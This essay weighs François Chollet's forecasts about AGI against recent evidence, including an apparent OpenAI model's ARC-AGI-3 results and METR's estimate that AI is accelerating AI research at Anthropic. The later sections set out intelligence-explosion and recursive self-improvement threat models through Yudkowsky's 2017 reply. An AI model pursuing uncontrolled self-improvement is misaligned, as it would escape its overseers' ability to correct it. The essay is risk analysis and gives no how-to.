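In May 2024 Chollet posted that in five years AI would still be unable to learn new skills as efficiently as humans from the same data. In 2025, after reasoning models arrived, he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. In February 2026 he predicted that models would solve ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year". The following month he put AGI around 2030 or in the early 2030s, no earlier than his 2025 estimate implied.

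Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster than Chollet forecast. After Astra's release he posted that it had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. Commenters in intenex's Hacker News thread quote this post and the one from February, in which he also warned that scores would rise fast if the big labs targeted the benchmark directly. The early result would fit that warning if OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, but ARC Prize does not say in its report on Astra whether it had. In September Chollet repeated the condition about labs targeting the benchmark, but he did not use it to excuse his forecast.

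### Few moves or little data

Astra's result also bears on his May 2024 prediction, whose deadline is more than two years away. *ARC Prize 2025*, which Chollet co-wrote, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. By that measure, Astra already learns new games more efficiently than people do.

Whether this refutes the prediction depends on what "the same data" means. If it means observations of the new task, a person and Astra both start each game with none, and Astra usually needs fewer moves to learn and win. If it means everything the learner has ever taken in, Astra is far less efficient than a person, because its training data, which the move count doesn't include, contained far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

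Chollet's 2019 definition counts only the prior knowledge that helps with the task, not the total amount of training, so it does not simply favour the second reading. Most of what Astra has read presumably does not help with moving coloured blocks. The relevant part might still be large, especially if OpenAI had it practise on similar games, but nobody has measured it. Human players also bring useful experience, often including years of video games.

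On the first reading, Astra has refuted the prediction for games of this kind, but not yet for new skills in general. ARC Prize points out that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. On the second reading, the prediction still looks safe, but it is a much weaker claim about what AI will be able to do. A company that wants a system to learn an unfamiliar job quickly has little reason to care how much data it was trained on beforehand.

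### Astra's notes

When Astra played with the standard harness, it wrote notes in its own shorthand. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists in order the changes Astra planned to make to the coloured mechanisms in a game. Others record the positions of objects, the rules and what each control does. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and compact.

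These notes can support Chollet's case for program synthesis, since Astra condensed each game into a few symbolic rules and planned with them. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to navigate the maze, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the game. This is close to the system Chollet wants to build at Ndea. Tufa Labs' competition entry, which ARC Prize describes as a small language model that plays by writing and running Python, also resembles that system.

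But the notes can also count against his claim that real reasoning needs discrete search. In the standard harness, Astra had no code interpreter, and ARC Prize had not built a search program around it. It wrote text, including the symbolic rules, and then chose a move. Unless OpenAI runs a separate search component behind its interface, a language model did what he had doubted such models could do.

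The second reading is stronger on architecture. Astra's notes suggest that Chollet was right about the value of short symbolic models, but he had expected a language model to need a separate component to search for them. The notes are weak evidence about how Astra wins, because the standard harness forces a model to compress what it knows into notes, and Astra scored much higher with the adapter, where it depended less on them. The programs Astra wrote are better evidence for Chollet, because a computer ran them and Astra could check the results against the game.

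### Domains with checkable answers

In *ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet and his colleagues also argue that reasoning models can automate any domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. Programming meets both conditions, since software can run and test code. A company can then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. They think a model's ability to reason therefore depends on what it knows, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. They accept that AI will transform most of the economy, but expect it to spread first to fields where companies can afford to collect the knowledge and build the checks.

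This account allows for a great deal of progress. The same paper gives models' limited ability to handle novel domains as a key reason they fall short of AGI. Less than six months later, Astra solved nearly all of the hidden games without instructions. Chollet can still reconcile that result with the paper's claim, because a program can check whether a player has won, so a lab could train a model on huge numbers of invented games. But unless OpenAI did something like this, Astra's result is evidence against his account.

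Mathematics is perhaps the clearest example of a field where answers can be checked. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team cited this proof and OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as signs that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalized them. The team also linked these results to setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring, the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

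The proof fits the two conditions, since the models have read a great deal of mathematics and a proof is either valid or not. But being able to check a proof does not provide the idea for it, and no model could have retrieved a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data. If automating a checkable domain includes solving its most famous open problem, the limit Chollet describes is much less restrictive than it sounded when he wrote about memorization in 2024. In March the foundation had still placed "paradigm-shifting innovation" well outside the reach of machines. It could answer that solving an existing problem is different from inventing a new way of thinking, but the boundary is unclear because hard proofs often need new concepts.

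ARC Prize plans to test that difference in ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. The test will target what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. Chollet's criterion in December 2024 was tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Inventing new ideas may not be easy for ordinary people, so ARC-AGI-4 will meet that criterion only if most people can do its tasks.

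## His case against existential risk from AI, and the replies

ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test whether AI can invent new ideas. An AI that could do so could presumably also invent better AI. Some researchers fear this would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates rapidly. They see it as a major source of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Chollet argued against the idea in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion".

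Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, answered that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He quotes the essay's title with "impossibility" in place of "implausibility". He goes through the essay almost line by line, but tries to show only that its arguments fail, not that an explosion will happen.

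### Whether intelligence can be general

In his essay, Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He wrote that an octopus is intelligent at being an octopus, and a human at being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. If a mind works only with a particular body, upbringing and set of problems, improving the brain alone achieves little, just as a faster conveyor belt does not speed up a whole factory.

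Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over every possible world, including worlds without any patterns, whereas the real one is full of them. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias:

> probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After four heads in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip a 5/6 probability of heads. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, someone who knew this from the start would predict slightly better, but the rule gets close within about a dozen flips. It can also learn a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. It can't detect that heads and tails strictly alternate, which a person sees at once. So it makes sense to call one learner more general than another, even if none succeeds in every possible world. Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that humans are the most general learners possible.

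He has the better argument, because the theorem is true but does not rule out a machine that, in the actual world, is more general than people. Chollet himself told Patel in 2024 that "we have general intelligence", by which he meant efficient learning. In 2017 he may have meant only that no mind is good at everything, but that weaker claim puts no useful limit on AI.

How much experience a mind needs in an unfamiliar setting is an empirical question. Yudkowsky granted that it always needs some, but asked why it should matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus body. GPT-6 Astra usually learned new games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people did, which supports him, but those games are much simpler than the physical world.

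### Brains and their surroundings

Chollet also argued that the environment limits what any one mind can do. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never seen writing. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop human intelligence. Even today, people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person.

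Yudkowsky objected that human brains are too alike to support this conclusion. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so his life is little evidence of what such a brain could do. The smartest chimpanzees cannot build rockets, and nobody infers from this that humans can't. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing itself and surpassed all human play within three days.

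These examples show that the range of human ability is not an upper limit for machines. But the comparison with chimpanzees also supports Chollet's argument. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but, like chimpanzees, built no rockets, so much of our power over the world comes from knowledge accumulated since then.

It is still uncertain how much a superhuman mind could do with today's knowledge. Yudkowsky mostly addressed this with rhetorical questions, such as whether such a mind couldn't "eat the stock market" or solve protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized system, has since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but this did not give it any power of its own.

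### Whether one mind can outdo a civilization

In Chollet's view, most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. He thought that no individual could build a superhuman AI, but that civilization would, through the work of countless people. The resulting AI, he thought, could no more build an AI superior to itself than any one of us could.

Yudkowsky pointed out that single programs had already surpassed all of civilization at chess and Go. He also mentioned a game in which chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. People pool their thinking poorly because speech is slow, and an AI with direct access to its own tools might not have that problem.

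Go is a favourable example for Yudkowsky because its rules never change and a program can practise against itself as often as needed. AI research also needs experiments, which take time and computing power. Yudkowsky allowed for this, guessing that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold. Chollet had written that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, which implies that faster thinking would hardly help. He gave no evidence for this claim, which is hard to believe.

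Language models make the contrast between one mind and a civilization less clear. Chollet was right that AI would depend on civilization's accumulated knowledge, since developers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing. But a model can absorb that writing in a single training run, and a company can then run thousands of copies. Researchers can measure whether those copies can do much to improve AI.

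### Does self-improvement speed up?

Chollet observed that self-improving systems are common. Robots help to build better robots, empires use their armies to expand, and investors reinvest their gains. He argued that none of these explodes, because bottlenecks appear and other forces push back, so progress tends to be linear or to follow an S-shaped curve that levels off. His closest comparison was science, where he estimated that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. As knowledge grows, scientists need longer training and specialize more narrowly, and coordinating them gets harder.

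Chollet even denied that any complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy does. He broadly agreed that science had progressed linearly in recent history, but he blamed bureaucracy and the need for every newborn to learn everything from scratch, whereas a machine can copy what another machine knows.

Economic growth refutes Chollet's sweeping claim but not his narrower one about science. He and his critic agree that discoveries are getting harder but disagree about why. AI will face the same obstacle if the easy discoveries are gone, but might avoid it if the trouble is mainly how humans learn and organize themselves. In 2017 neither of them had data on AI doing AI research.

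### METR's estimate

Such data now exist. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying internal figures from Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Ben Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain this. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

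Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much help that would take. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. The calculation treats a model's capability as its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, totaling two. If compute still contributes one unit and the total has doubled to four, algorithms must now contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

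Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the desired gain, so a two- to threefold gain requires work to go four to nine times faster. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

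Cotra's last adjustment is for the same obstacle that Chollet described, that discoveries get harder as a field advances. It means that AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. But Chollet expected such obstacles to cancel out the gains from self-improvement, and at Anthropic they have not done so yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists as one of METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

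The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which Chollet already expects AI to master. But AI that is merely skilled at AI research could still accelerate it, so Chollet could not defend his argument about speed by saying that METR measured skill and not intelligence.

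Even if the estimate is right, it does not prove that an explosion is coming, because progress could double in speed once and then stay at the new pace. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds in this way, simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

Chollet can also appeal to his S-shaped curve, which gets steeper before it levels off. That would fit the data, but it isn't very reassuring, since the curve could level off far above human ability. Yudkowsky had made the same point in the MIRI reply by comparing AI to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still hot enough to kill you.

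The essay also predicted that "antagonistic processes" would arise in response to self-improvement and squash it. There are signs of such a reaction. The headline of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) refers to one, and Mowshowitz writes that governments could stop the labs or the labs could choose to stop. If they do, Chollet's forecast of slower progress may come true. But progress would have slowed because people took the danger seriously, so the slowdown would be a poor reason to dismiss the danger.

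### Two claims about risk

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Chollet also objected on X that the technology was not capable enough, writing that no AI model or technique could pose an extinction risk "at this time and for the foreseeable future". The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30* includes his post in a collection of reactions to the statement. Some other critics in the collection, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, were more worried about people using AI to accumulate power and wealth.

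This claim depends heavily on his doubts about LLMs. A year later he told Patel that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but generalized no better. If so, nobody needed to worry about where scaling would lead. He has since credited reasoning models with real adaptation and come to expect AGI around 2030 or in the early 2030s. Both changes weaken his 2023 case, especially its claim about the foreseeable future.

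The 2017 essay makes a stronger claim, that even human-level AI would not lead to runaway self-improvement. Chollet wrote it before the first GPT model existed, and the claim does not depend on his view of LLMs. Someone could believe that LLMs will reach human level and still expect gradual progress afterwards, or agree with Chollet that LLMs are a dead end and still fear whatever replaces them. The replacement could be a system like the one he is building at Ndea, which is supposed to improve by adding to its own library of programs. The 2017 claim therefore matters more to his position now than it did when he thought AGI was a long way off.

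On 20 January 2024, Chollet posted a thread comparing popular ideas of AGI to the Philosopher's Stone, which alchemists believed could turn base metals into gold and prolong life. The comparison is consistent with the essay and with his earlier complaint that people treat intelligence as a superpower, but as an analogy it adds no evidence.

He gave a more useful account to Patel, though they were not discussing extinction. He described intelligence as a way of finding a path through possible future situations. Once someone sets a goal, intelligence finds the best route to it, but it cannot plan a route through areas it has no information about. This explains why a brilliant mind might achieve little without information, but not why a system with plenty of information and a harmful goal would be safe.

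There is no known statement from 2025 or 2026 in which Chollet revises the 2017 argument or responds to METR's estimate.

### Dangers he takes seriously

Chollet does worry about some uses of AI, and in a 2018 essay, "What worries me about AI", he warned that companies and governments could use it to manipulate people on a large scale. A social network can observe how its users behave and choose what they see, so its algorithms can learn which posts change users' opinions or behaviour. He wanted users to control the goals of these algorithms.

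A recommendation system can do this without being intelligent in Chollet's sense, because it needs only a narrow skill and a lot of data. So a lack of intelligence does not make a system safe, because the system could still be very good at something harmful.
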